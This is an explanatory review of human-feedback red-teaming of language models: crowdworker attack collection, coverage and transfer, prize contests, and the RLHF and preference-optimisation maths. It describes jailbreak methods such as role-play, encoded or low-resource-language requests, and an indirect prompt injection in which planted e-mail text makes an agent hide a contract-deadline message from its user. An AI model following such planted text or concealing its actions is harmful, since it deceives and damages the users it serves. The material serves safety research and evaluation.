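# Human-feedback red-teaming of language models and its limited coverage of unseen attacks

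## Red teaming, human feedback and coverage

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it fail so that its developer can measure and reduce the failures. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned to produce text from a very large body of it. The people testing the model, called the red team, send it messages meant to draw out something harmful, such as instructions for a crime or abuse of a group of people, and judge how bad the replies are. The developer then uses those judgements to train the model to reply better. This training uses only the attacks that the red team thought of, and other people will think of different ones once the model is public.

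The term "red teaming" comes from the military. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace it to American Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended and fixed the weaknesses. The practice spread to computer security and airport security before AI developers adopted it. Verma and colleagues distinguish it from benchmark testing, which typically runs a model through a fixed set of questions and scores the answers against a standard. They compare benchmark testing to running existing software tests, and red teaming to looking for new bugs and writing tests for them. A fixed set of questions can reveal only the failures that its writers foresaw. Red teamers try to find other failures, though their foresight is limited too.

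The model under attack is called the target model. An attack is any input intended to make the model respond or act in an unwanted way. It can be a single prompt (the text that a user types), a whole conversation, or text planted where the model will read it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) covers two broad classes of attack. A jailbreak tries to get content that the developer has trained the model to refuse. A prompt injection makes the model follow instructions that its developer or user did not authorise, and it may be in a web page or file that the model opens during a harmless task.

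### Why developers test before release, and why the testing never finishes

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) quotes Microsoft's explanation that it had prepared for many types of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack". This illustrates the coverage problem, since a developer can prepare for many attacks and still miss one. It also shows why early red teaming is useful. If the red team finds a vulnerability first, the developer can fix it before anyone is hurt or embarrassed.

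A developer could instead leave the model as it is and filter its replies before they reach the user. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on a filter, because the model may have to generate several replies before one passes, which is expensive, and possibly none will pass. They conclude that it is better to test the model before release and train the fault out of it. Developers now treat the two approaches as complementary. In its public announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI plans to use red teaming alongside layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

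Red teamers cannot test every message a model might receive. If a model reads text in pieces, each a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible messages only twenty pieces long has 94 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones are still far too many to test, and real conversations are much longer. The number of possible messages grows exponentially with length, and according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), this makes a thorough search for all types of attack intractable, even with automated methods. One safe reply also doesn't show that a prompt will always get a safe reply, because a language model normally picks its words partly by chance and may answer the same message differently next time.

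The variety of possible prompts is perhaps a greater difficulty for a red team than their number. If the prompts all resembled one another, a sample could represent the rest, but jailbreaks take very different forms. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the forms they had taken by then, including persuasive text, assumed personas, languages with little training data, encoded requests, very long inputs and pictures made from keyboard characters. A team that has not thought of encoding requests will not discover that attack by writing more persuasive messages.

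In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", even though they studied a model that could only converse. Many models now work as agents that browse websites, handle files and run code for users. OpenAI researcher Nikhil Kandpal told MIT Technology Review (*Meet GPT-Red*, 2026) that with such uses "the risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows", meaning that there are more places to plant an attack and a successful one does more damage.

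### How a human judgement changes a model

A developer first trains a chatbot on a huge collection of text, then on examples of good answers to instructions. Training on human preferences usually comes next, and the red team's work affects the model at this stage.

People find it easier to compare two responses than to score each one consistently, so the developer shows a person two responses to the same message and asks which is better or, in red teaming, which is more harmful. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train a preference model, a second model that gives each response a score. This model can score any number of responses that no person has read.

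In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score for how well it did, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes a response and the preference model scores it. Over many repetitions, the language model shifts towards responses that people would probably have preferred, if the preference model has learned their preferences correctly.

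Red teaming with human feedback is a form of adversarial training, in which researchers construct attacks and then train the system to handle them. The attacks can come from people or programs. When they come from people, the red team's choice of attacks limits both the preference model and the target model. The preference model is trained to score replies to the attacks in its data, so its score for a reply to an unfamiliar attack is an extrapolation. The target model is trained only on prompts that somebody supplied. An attack that nobody wrote down can therefore succeed either because the target model was never trained on it, or because the preference model would have scored the reply wrongly if it had been.

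### What coverage means

A red team's coverage is the share of all the attacks that work on a target model that the team has found. Coverage can also be measured by type of attack, so if 100 types work on a model and the team finds 30, its coverage is 30%. In practice, nobody knows the total, because the team can count the types it found but not the ones it missed.

So researchers use quantities they can count, which can be high even when coverage is poor. If 100 types of attack work against a model, a team with 10,000 working prompts that are all variations on one type has covered 1% of the types. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts (or, in some studies, of goals) on which an attack works, could still be 90%. Variety is a better sign of coverage, but it is also unreliable. Hong and colleagues point out that a small set of dissimilar attacks counts as diverse without covering the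 range of attacks that work. Five types with nothing in common would score very well on a measure of diversity but cover only 5% of the types.

Perez and colleagues note that if none of the test messages produces a harmful reply, the tester has evidence of low risk only for messages of the kind tested.

The figure of 100 is a simplification. The total depends on what a team counts as one type, so a team that treats all role-playing attacks as a single type will report a different percentage from one that splits them into twenty. A type that is rare in testing may also be common in use, which is why Perez and colleagues advise testers to examine small groups of failures as well as large ones. The total also changes over time. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists as one limit of red teaming that it captures risks at one moment, while models keep changing. Retraining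 stops some attacks from working, and giving a model access to e-mail allows new ones that did not exist when the red team did its work.

Researchers can show that coverage is incomplete by finding a working type of attack that another group missed. Ganguli and colleagues did this when their own informal attempts turned up types absent from their crowd's data. No comparable observation could show that coverage is complete, so most useful statements about coverage are comparisons between teams or methods on the same target model.

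### Search and transfer

The complaint that red teaming has "limited coverage" conflates two problems. The red team's search may miss some working attacks, and training on the attacks it finds may not protect the model against the rest. An unseen attack is one of a kind absent from the training data, and transfer is any protection against unseen attacks that a model gains from training on known ones. Casper and colleagues open their paper with both problems, noting that nobody can search all the inputs and that adversarial training struggles with failures that differ from the attacks in the training data.

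The example of the 100 types shows why the two questions need separate answers. Suppose training stops all 30 types the team found. If that protection transfers fully, the other 70 also stop working, and the narrow search did no harm. If none of it transfers, all 70 still work. One developer might find 30 types and get enough transfer to stop half of the unseen 70, which leaves 35 working. Another might find 60 types and get no transfer, which leaves 40. If all types matter equally, the first developer has the safer model despite finding half as many types.

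According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, adversarial training sometimes makes language models less robust to attacks they were not trained on.

An early experiment shows how the two questions are mixed together in real data. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked paid online workers to write offensive messages that a classifier, a program that labels messages safe or offensive, would label safe. They retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the exercise for three rounds. They scored each version with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of offensive messages the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The version trained on the first round scored 71.8 on messages from that round that were kept out of training, and 32.1 on messages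 from the third.

That is probably weak transfer, but the comparison is not clean. By the third round, the crowdworkers were writing messages to get past a later version of the classifier, which had trained on everything the earlier version had seen and more, so the messages were selected for being hard. The earlier version's score of zero on the second round is uninformative, because the crowdworkers had to submit messages that it passed as safe. Training on the third round's messages raised the score on that round to only 59.9, so even attacks of a known kind kept getting through.

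The selection that distorts the measurement also happens outside the laboratory, where attackers look for what still works. When Dinan and colleagues asked people for offensive messages, 18.2% of the messages contained a word from a list of common obscenities. That figure fell to 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% by the third when people had to get past the classifier. The attacks that a red team misses are therefore worse than a random set of missed attacks would be, because determined users will look for them.

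Researchers who think search is the bottleneck will want more testers with more varied knowledge, or programs that write attacks. Those who worry about transfer to unseen attacks will want to change the training itself. Casper and colleagues, for instance, disturb the model's internal state during training instead of its prompts, so they need no example of the attack they hope to stop. A wider search may also improve transfer. Wallace and colleagues argue that models overfit to the attack patterns in small data sets, learning to resist those patterns and little else. If they are right, a model trained on many different attacks is less likely to rely on the surface features of a few.

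### From crowdworkers to trained attackers

Research on red teaming has so far mostly widened the search for attacks. In 2019 Dinan and colleagues had people attack a classifier. A year later Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, had crowdworkers attack chatbots directly, collecting 5,784 dialogues in which the workers tried to goad a bot into unsafe replies. In 2022 Perez and colleagues had one language model write questions for another and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies, while Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from human red teamers. Models that write attacks tend to settle on a few that succeed, so in 2024 Hong and colleagues added a novelty reward, which gives the attacker extra reward for attacks that differ from those it has already generated. The models in all these studies date from before 2025,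 and their scores are out of date. Hong and colleagues' attacker had 137 million parameters, which was very small even then. In July 2026 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an attacker used mainly for prompt injection against agents, trained with computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

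## How people find attacks and which ones they miss

Ganguli and colleagues left an unusually full record of how a developer gets people to attack its models. They collected the attacks at Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022 and published them with the instructions, the pay and a list of what they knew the data lacked. The gaps in the data matter more today than the old models do, because they come from what the attackers knew and how Anthropic recruited, paid and instructed them. Anyone assembling a red team today has to make the same choices.

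### Anthropic's 2022 procedure

The red team consisted of 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Of these, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and 17 from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.

Workers read a warning about upsetting content and then their task, which was to "make the AI behave badly". The instructions included a few suggested topics. Workers were to be creative, keep to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity, but could otherwise attack the model however they liked. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack and then began to chat. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At every turn the model gave two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one.

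The second response gave the worker another chance to find a bad response, and each choice between the two became training data for the preference model. Anthropic deliberately didn't define "harmful" and let the workers decide what it meant.

At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on five different topics, and a worker who finished one task could take another.

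The workers attacked twelve models, four kinds in three sizes, without knowing which one they were talking to. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 went to a single model, whose only safety measure was fourteen sample conversations that showed it how to behave. The researchers wanted the comparisons from that model to train their preference model. Models trained with RLHF received 7,871 attacks, about a fifth of the total.

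Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. At those rates, the 38,961 attacks (about 7,800 sets) cost between $58,000 and $74,000, or $1.50 to $1.90 each. The few Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour, but workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so the freelancers were paid at most about $10 per set and hardly change the total. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and estimate that engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. At two or more sets an hour, the attacks took at most 3,900 hours, about what two full-time employees work in a year.

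### How far people agree that an attack worked

The workers counted about 35% of their own attacks as successes. To check whether others agreed, the researchers randomly selected 1,000 conversations, half with a model trained with RLHF and half with the model given only the sample conversations. Three reviewers rated each conversation on the same scale.

Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of pairs of raters who agree and C is the share who would agree if everyone assigned ratings at random in the same overall proportions. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Between the original worker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or a 4 as a success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the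 original worker. They call this "poor to fair agreement".

If two raters each call 35% of attacks successful, they would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 then means that they actually agree about 77% of the time. They disagree about whether an attack worked in nearly one case in four, so any success rate or count of working attacks based on such ratings is uncertain.

The effect on the preference model is harder to judge because it was trained on choices between pairs of responses, and the reviewers rated whole conversations without repeating those choices. The choices may be more reliable than the ratings, since comparing is easier than scoring, but only one person made each choice.

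Random labeling errors, such as hasty clicks on the wrong response, mostly cancel out over many thousands of choices, but errors that many workers share do not. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers weren't sure that these workers could evaluate the replies. Someone who knows no chemistry might well choose a frightening but useless recipe over a dull one that works. If most workers make that mistake, the preference model learns it, and more data from the same crowd only reinforces it. The labels are therefore likely to be least accurate for requests where a harmful reply would be most dangerous.

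### Why the crowd missed what it missed

About 50 of the 324 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. The attacks therefore reflect a narrower range of ideas than the total number of workers suggests. Workers could take as many tasks as they liked, and a few dozen apparently treated it as a steady job. The researchers checked whether these prolific workers had distorted the comparison between models and found that they hadn't. But no statistical correction can supply the additional attacks that the other 270 or so workers might have written.

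The pay made this worse because Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, so the quickest way to a decent wage was to think less about each one. Some wrote a template asking for an insult, with blanks for a group of people and the insult's first letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, such a template yields 520 attacks, all of one type. Specialists in protecting people who handle disturbing content had advised Anthropic to pay for time instead of output, mainly to spare workers stress. Anthropic did this for its Upwork reviewers. Hourly pay would probably have discouraged the templates too, though it wouldn't have rewarded originality.

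Recruitment also narrowed the search. All the workers lived in the United States, and of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, none was under 25 and only two were over 65. A crowd like this is unlikely to try attacks in languages with little training data, which later proved to be one way to jailbreak models. Ganguli and colleagues compare their crowd with the red team for DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator, whose members were chosen for their expertise. That team reported problems with copyright and trademarks, a category absent from Anthropic's results. The two systems are very different, so expertise may explain only part of this.

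No attack in the data concerned computer code, though the models had been trained on some Python and could presumably have been asked for malicious software. The researchers think more expert attackers might have tried this, and that the instructions, which were kept vague to encourage creativity, could have mentioned code. But the instructions also asked workers to get the AI to "say" obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, and a person who reads that will think of insults before software.

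When reviewers labelled a sample of the attacks, the five most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Requests for advice on committing violence and attacks aimed at lying and cheating seem to have succeeded more often than attempts to elicit offensive language. The crowd put a great deal of effort into offensive language even though the models failed less often there.

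Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the rarer topics. Anthropic had told workers to stay within their own tolerance for disturbing material. That was surely right, but it meant that some of the worst subjects got less testing. A developer who wants those subjects tested needs people who have agreed to work on them and have support for it.

The crowd's data contained no role-play attacks, which is its clearest omission. Anthropic's own staff found these attacks by asking an RLHF-trained model to play a malevolent character, which got it to produce offensive material it would otherwise have withheld. The staff knew the model had been trained to be helpful, and the attack exploits that helpfulness. The crowdworkers didn't know which model they were facing, and four times out of five it hadn't been trained with RLHF. Most of them had little need for role-play, because a model without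 that training would often produce harmful text when simply asked.

### How instructions steer a red team

Anthropic's experience suggests that a red team finds roughly what it is told to look for, but a single exercise can't show how much the wording of its instructions matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) tried to measure this. It compared 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones, and found thirteen ways they differed, such as how long the instructions were and whether they defined harm.

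They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They started from five real texts written for human red teams, including one from Anthropic in 2022. A language model rewrote each text to name each of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at each of three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For bodily harm, the least detailed version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

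The model that had rewritten the instructions also followed them, with no people involved in the attacks. It wrote 100 attacks for each set of instructions and revised them with a standard automated method. The researchers tried every attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave a usable result. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, counting 6 or more as a success.

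| Instructions | Attack success rate (share of attempts) |
|---|---|
| Name a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower category of it | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition of harm | 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail hide opposite patterns across types of harm. For autonomy and physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific. On GLM-5.2, the strongest of the five targets, attacks on physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with narrower ones. This is probably because developers guard most carefully against well-known dangers, so models refuse when an attacker goes straight to one. For psychological harm, the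 most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%.

Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifts the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the target model. From a starting success rate of 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. The kind of harm therefore matters nearly as much as the target model, though neither matters a great deal among these five targets. Together, the properties in the table explain only about 6% of the variation in results. The main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

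The findings on examples and definitions are the weakest. Each of the five original texts either had worked examples or didn't, and the rewriting preserved this. With so few texts, any other difference between them could explain the gap between 21.7% and 14.4%. The findings on kinds of harm and levels of detail don't have this problem, because the researchers varied both within every text.

It is also uncertain how much of this applies to people. A model told to write 20 attacks will write them from the text it is given, whereas a person may skim the text, ask a question or pursue their own ideas. The researchers say that simulations are no substitute for studies with human participants.

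Their broadest claim is that coverage is "a design decision" and not something a red team discovers. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, since it measured how often attacks succeeded and not how many types there were. Anthropic's data are better evidence, because they lacked a whole category of attack that the instructions had never mentioned. A developer can't fix this just by adding code to the list, because the next omission will be something else nobody thought to list. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known risks with free exploration. Their own reviewers often had to label an attack's topic "other", even with twenty labels to choose from.

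### Enthusiasts and experts

Within months of Anthropic's collection, many people were attacking language models without pay. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a professional penetration tester (someone hired to break into computer systems), an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

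Most of the interviewees attacked models out of curiosity and for fun, and partly because they worried about the harm the models might do. The researchers compiled a list of 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. They describe a team effort in which people posted their discoveries and others built on them. Anthropic's Upwork workers had a shared chat channel, but its Mechanical Turk workers had no such arrangement. New types of attack often start with an idea that may not work, and people paid by the set have little reason to spend an evening on one.

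Enthusiasts also miss some attacks. Inie and colleagues recruited from people who published their attacks, which left out anyone who kept an attack secret in order to use it. Nearly all the interviewees were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, and four agreed to talk. New interviews added little by the end, but that only shows that the list was nearly complete for this group at that time.

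Red-teamers without specialist knowledge, however enthusiastic, can't judge whether a recipe for a nerve agent would work, so developers have increasingly turned to specialists, as Ganguli and colleagues recommended in 2022. In 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft said it agreed because testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only such institutions and the agencies they work with have.

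Microsoft has also tried to widen recruitment in other ways. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Siva Kumar (2026) announced an alliance with universities, independent researchers and experts in particular regions. Regional experts may recognise insults, rumours or dangerous advice that an entirely American crowd would consider harmless.

Specialists improve the labels as much as the search. A chemist comparing two responses knows which one is dangerous, so the errors that lay raters share should largely disappear for questions about chemistry. But experts are scarce and expensive, and each covers a small area. A biologist hired to ask about pathogens also has no particular skill at disguising the request. The role-play attack required only an idea about how the model had been trained, with no knowledge of any harmful subject.

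### Prize contests

A contest recruits differently, by letting anyone enter and paying those who succeed. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests AI models for their developers, has run several. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which participants attacked 22 models working as agents with simulated tools. The UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories.

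Later in 2025, Gray Swan held a contest on indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can only plant text for the model to read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. Of these, 18 involved tools such as e-mail or home automation, 15 involved programming, and 8 had the agent operate a screen and mouse. Each scenario had a harmless task, a place where the participant could insert text, and a harmful action to bring about. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. The text planted in a marketing e-mail has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

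An attack normally won only if it triggered the action and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it. The program's check removes much of the disagreement found in Anthropic's ratings, because questions such as whether an e-mail has been marked as read have a definite answer. Judging concealment is still somewhat subjective.

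Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with 8.5% of attempts succeeding, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5%. The final results cover 37 scenarios, since the organisers left out four from a trial round. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 and Opus in 13 (35%). A single attempt against Opus was therefore very likely to fail, but persistent people got through in about a third of the scenarios.

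These rates come from models of late 2025, tested under conditions that favoured the attacker. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and a real attacker usually has neither advantage. The organisers also asked the companies to switch off any separate filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning. But participants had only one attempt in each conversation and couldn't adapt to the agent's response.

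The contest's prize money comes to about 15 cents per attempt, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic's crowd cost, because most participants work for little or nothing. Both figures exclude the cost of running the platform and the models.

Dziemian and colleagues afterwards tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. People attacking a weak model find easy attacks that a stronger model already resists, and have no reason to look further. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's decision in 2022 to collect nearly half of its attacks using a model with hardly any safety measures. Those attacks were useful for training a preference model, which needs examples of bad responses, but they were probably little help in predicting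 how the better-trained model would fail.

### What the contests leave open

Contests attract skill that hired crowds lack and give people a reason to persist against a model that resists them. But Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also found five groups of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. In four of the groups, every attack came from one person. The largest group, which presents the situation to the model as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without the one participant who found it, the contest might have missed its broadest weakness. Others might have found it too, since the participants shared much background knowledge, but nobody else did in this contest.

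The same group of attacks shows that people still reuse templates when they compete for prizes instead of earning wages. It contains 63 attacks that differ only by a sentence or a few words. Reusing a wording that works is sensible when the aim is to break as many scenarios as possible, and it usefully shows the developer how far one weakness extends. But it also inflates the number of successes without adding a new type of attack.

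On every model, successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate per attempt until the end. If the participants had been running out of attacks, the rate should have dropped. The result is hard to interpret because either there were many more attacks to find or people were reusing the ones they had. For some models the count rose sharply at certain points, which Dziemian and colleagues connect with the discovery of wordings that participants then reused.

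A contest can also find only the kinds of harm its organisers choose in advance. In each of the 41 scenarios, every participant is trying to cause the same action. Anthropic's crowd, by contrast, could attack on any subject. Inie and colleagues raise a related doubt about HackAPrompt, an earlier contest in which the goal was almost always to make the model print one particular sentence. They ask whether this goal shaped the strategies people used. Even within the 2025 contest, the most successful strategies differed almost entirely between tasks involving tools, programming and screens. A new kind of task for agents is therefore likely to have weaknesses that the old scenarios wouldn't have revealed.

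Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios and current models, which keeps the results up to date as models and attacks change. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest ran in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the prizes, and the organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

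The supply of people may become the tighter limit. When Gray Swan opened its contest platform in September 2024, the targets were chatbots, and the most successful participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes considerably more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the platform's online community, and he says that number would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. It now offers exercises for beginners and invites the best participants to join paid testing work. Fredrikson, who has a business interest in recruiting participants, thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could still become competent without years of experience.

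## How labelled attacks are used to retrain the model

Whoever finds the attacks, the developer gets conversations in which a model behaved badly and people's judgements of its responses. The developer has to convert these judgements into scores before retraining the model.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained models on its red-team data. It gives the example of a red-team worker asking a chatbot for help planning a bank robbery. Suppose one of the chatbot's two responses offers suggestions and the other declines. The worker picks the suggestions as more harmful, so the refusal counts as the preferred response. The conversation and the two marked responses form one labelled pair.

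### From a choice to a score

The preference model starts as a copy of a language model, with its final layer changed so that it produces a single number instead of the next word. It reads the conversation and one response, and the number is that response's score, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

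P = sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d)

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the refusal scores 0.5 and the suggestions score −1.0, the difference is 1.5 and the refusal has an 82% chance.

The worker did prefer the refusal, so the preference model should have given that choice a high probability. Its error on the pair, called the loss, is

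loss = −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_other)

where log is the natural logarithm. Here the loss is 0.20. If the two scores had been the other way round, the probability would have been 18% and the loss 1.70. Training repeatedly adjusts the preference model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) in the direction that lowers the loss. The push on the scores is about four and a half times as strong when they are the wrong way round as when they are the right way round, so the pairs that the preference model gets wrong change it most.

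Workers often disagree. If 70% of them call one response more harmful than another, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.85, which gives a probability of 70%. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how consistently people choose, not how much harm a response could do. The gap will be wide if everyone ranks a mildly rude reply below a polite one, but narrow if workers are split over whether a working recipe for poison is worse than a vague answer.

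Meta partly addressed this when it trained its chatbot Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators also recorded how much better the preferred response was. Meta then changed the loss so that a stronger preference required a wider gap between the two responses' scores. But people can strongly prefer one of two harmless responses, so the strength of a preference doesn't measure harm directly.

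The response that annotators prefer can also be unsafe. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs and both were safe in 47%. Only 18% contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. The resulting preference model matched the annotators' choices on 94% of the pairs in Meta's safety test set where they had marked one response as significantly better. Where they saw almost no difference, it matched their choices on only 55% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

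### From scores to a changed model

The developer can now train the target model with RLHF, using the scores of its responses to the training prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to be maximised as

average score − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the target model before RLHF. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the responses that the new model writes. It is zero if the two models are the same and grows as the new model departs from the reference model. The number β sets the size of this KL penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the target model towards text unlike the preference model's data, where high scores are unreliable, or towards repeating a single high-scoring response.

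For any one prompt, the best possible result has an exact formula:

new probability = reference probability × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference probability × exp(r / β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose the target model responds to a prompt with a harmful response 20% of the time and a refusal 80% of the time. The harmful response scores 2 points lower than the refusal, and β is 1. Only the difference in score matters, so we can set the refusal's score to 0 and the harmful response's to −2. The harmful response then has a weight of 0.20 × e^−2 = 0.027, and the refusal has a weight of 0.80. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the harmful response a probability of about 3%.

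The KL penalty keeps the probability of the harmful response from falling to zero. At 3%, the average score is −0.07 and the penalty is 0.12, for a total of −0.19. Removing the harmful response would raise the average score to 0 but increase the penalty to 0.22, for a slightly worse total of −0.22. With β at 0.5, the probability would fall to about 0.5%, and with β at 2 it would fall only to about 8%.

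If the preference model gives both responses the same score, the probability of the harmful response stays at 20% however long training continues. If it wrongly scores the harmful response 1 point above the refusal, that probability rises to about 40%, so training would make the target model more dangerous on that prompt. Labelling errors that many workers share can have this effect.

Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. Bai and colleagues set β to only 0.001, and the KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points. They suspected it was unnecessary. With a penalty this small, the result depends more on when the developer stops training.

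The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and the average score includes only the prompts used in training. A prompt that the developer never samples therefore adds no training signal. Training on other prompts can still change the model's response to it, because the same parameters produce every response. Experiments are needed to determine whether such changes protect against unseen attacks.

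Bai and colleagues tried to cover more prompts by showing a language model about ten good prompts written by people and asking it for more. This produced 369,000 prompts, which they added to 137,000 from their human data. They report that training was about equally efficient on both kinds and that they combined them for diversity. However, a model imitating ten examples will probably produce variations on familiar requests more often than new types of attack.

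Some developers skip the separate preference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula above to express the score in terms of the new and reference probabilities. Their method, direct preference optimisation, applies the preference model's loss straight to the target model, raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the other. This is simpler than RLHF and needs less computation, but it learns from the same labelled pairs.

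### Picking the best of sixteen responses

A preference model can also make a chatbot safer without retraining it. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes several responses, the preference model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Ganguli and colleagues generated sixteen responses and showed their red-team workers the best two.

If 20% of the responses to a prompt are harmful, the chance that sixteen sampled responses are all harmful is less than one in a hundred billion. Even if 90% are harmful, at least one of the sixteen is harmless about 81% of the time. These figures assume that the responses are independent and that the preference model always ranks a harmless response first. If its scores don't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, the user gets a harmful response as often as if one were picked at random.

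Rejection sampling is easy to set up but takes a lot of compute to run, since the chatbot writes sixteen responses for every one it sends. RLHF takes a lot of compute during training, after which the model writes only one response. Ganguli and colleagues expected the two methods to behave similarly because both relied on the same kind of preference model.

The researchers compared each kind of model in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones according to the preference model's scores, while size made little difference to the other kinds. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no kind of model becoming clearly harder to attack as it grew.

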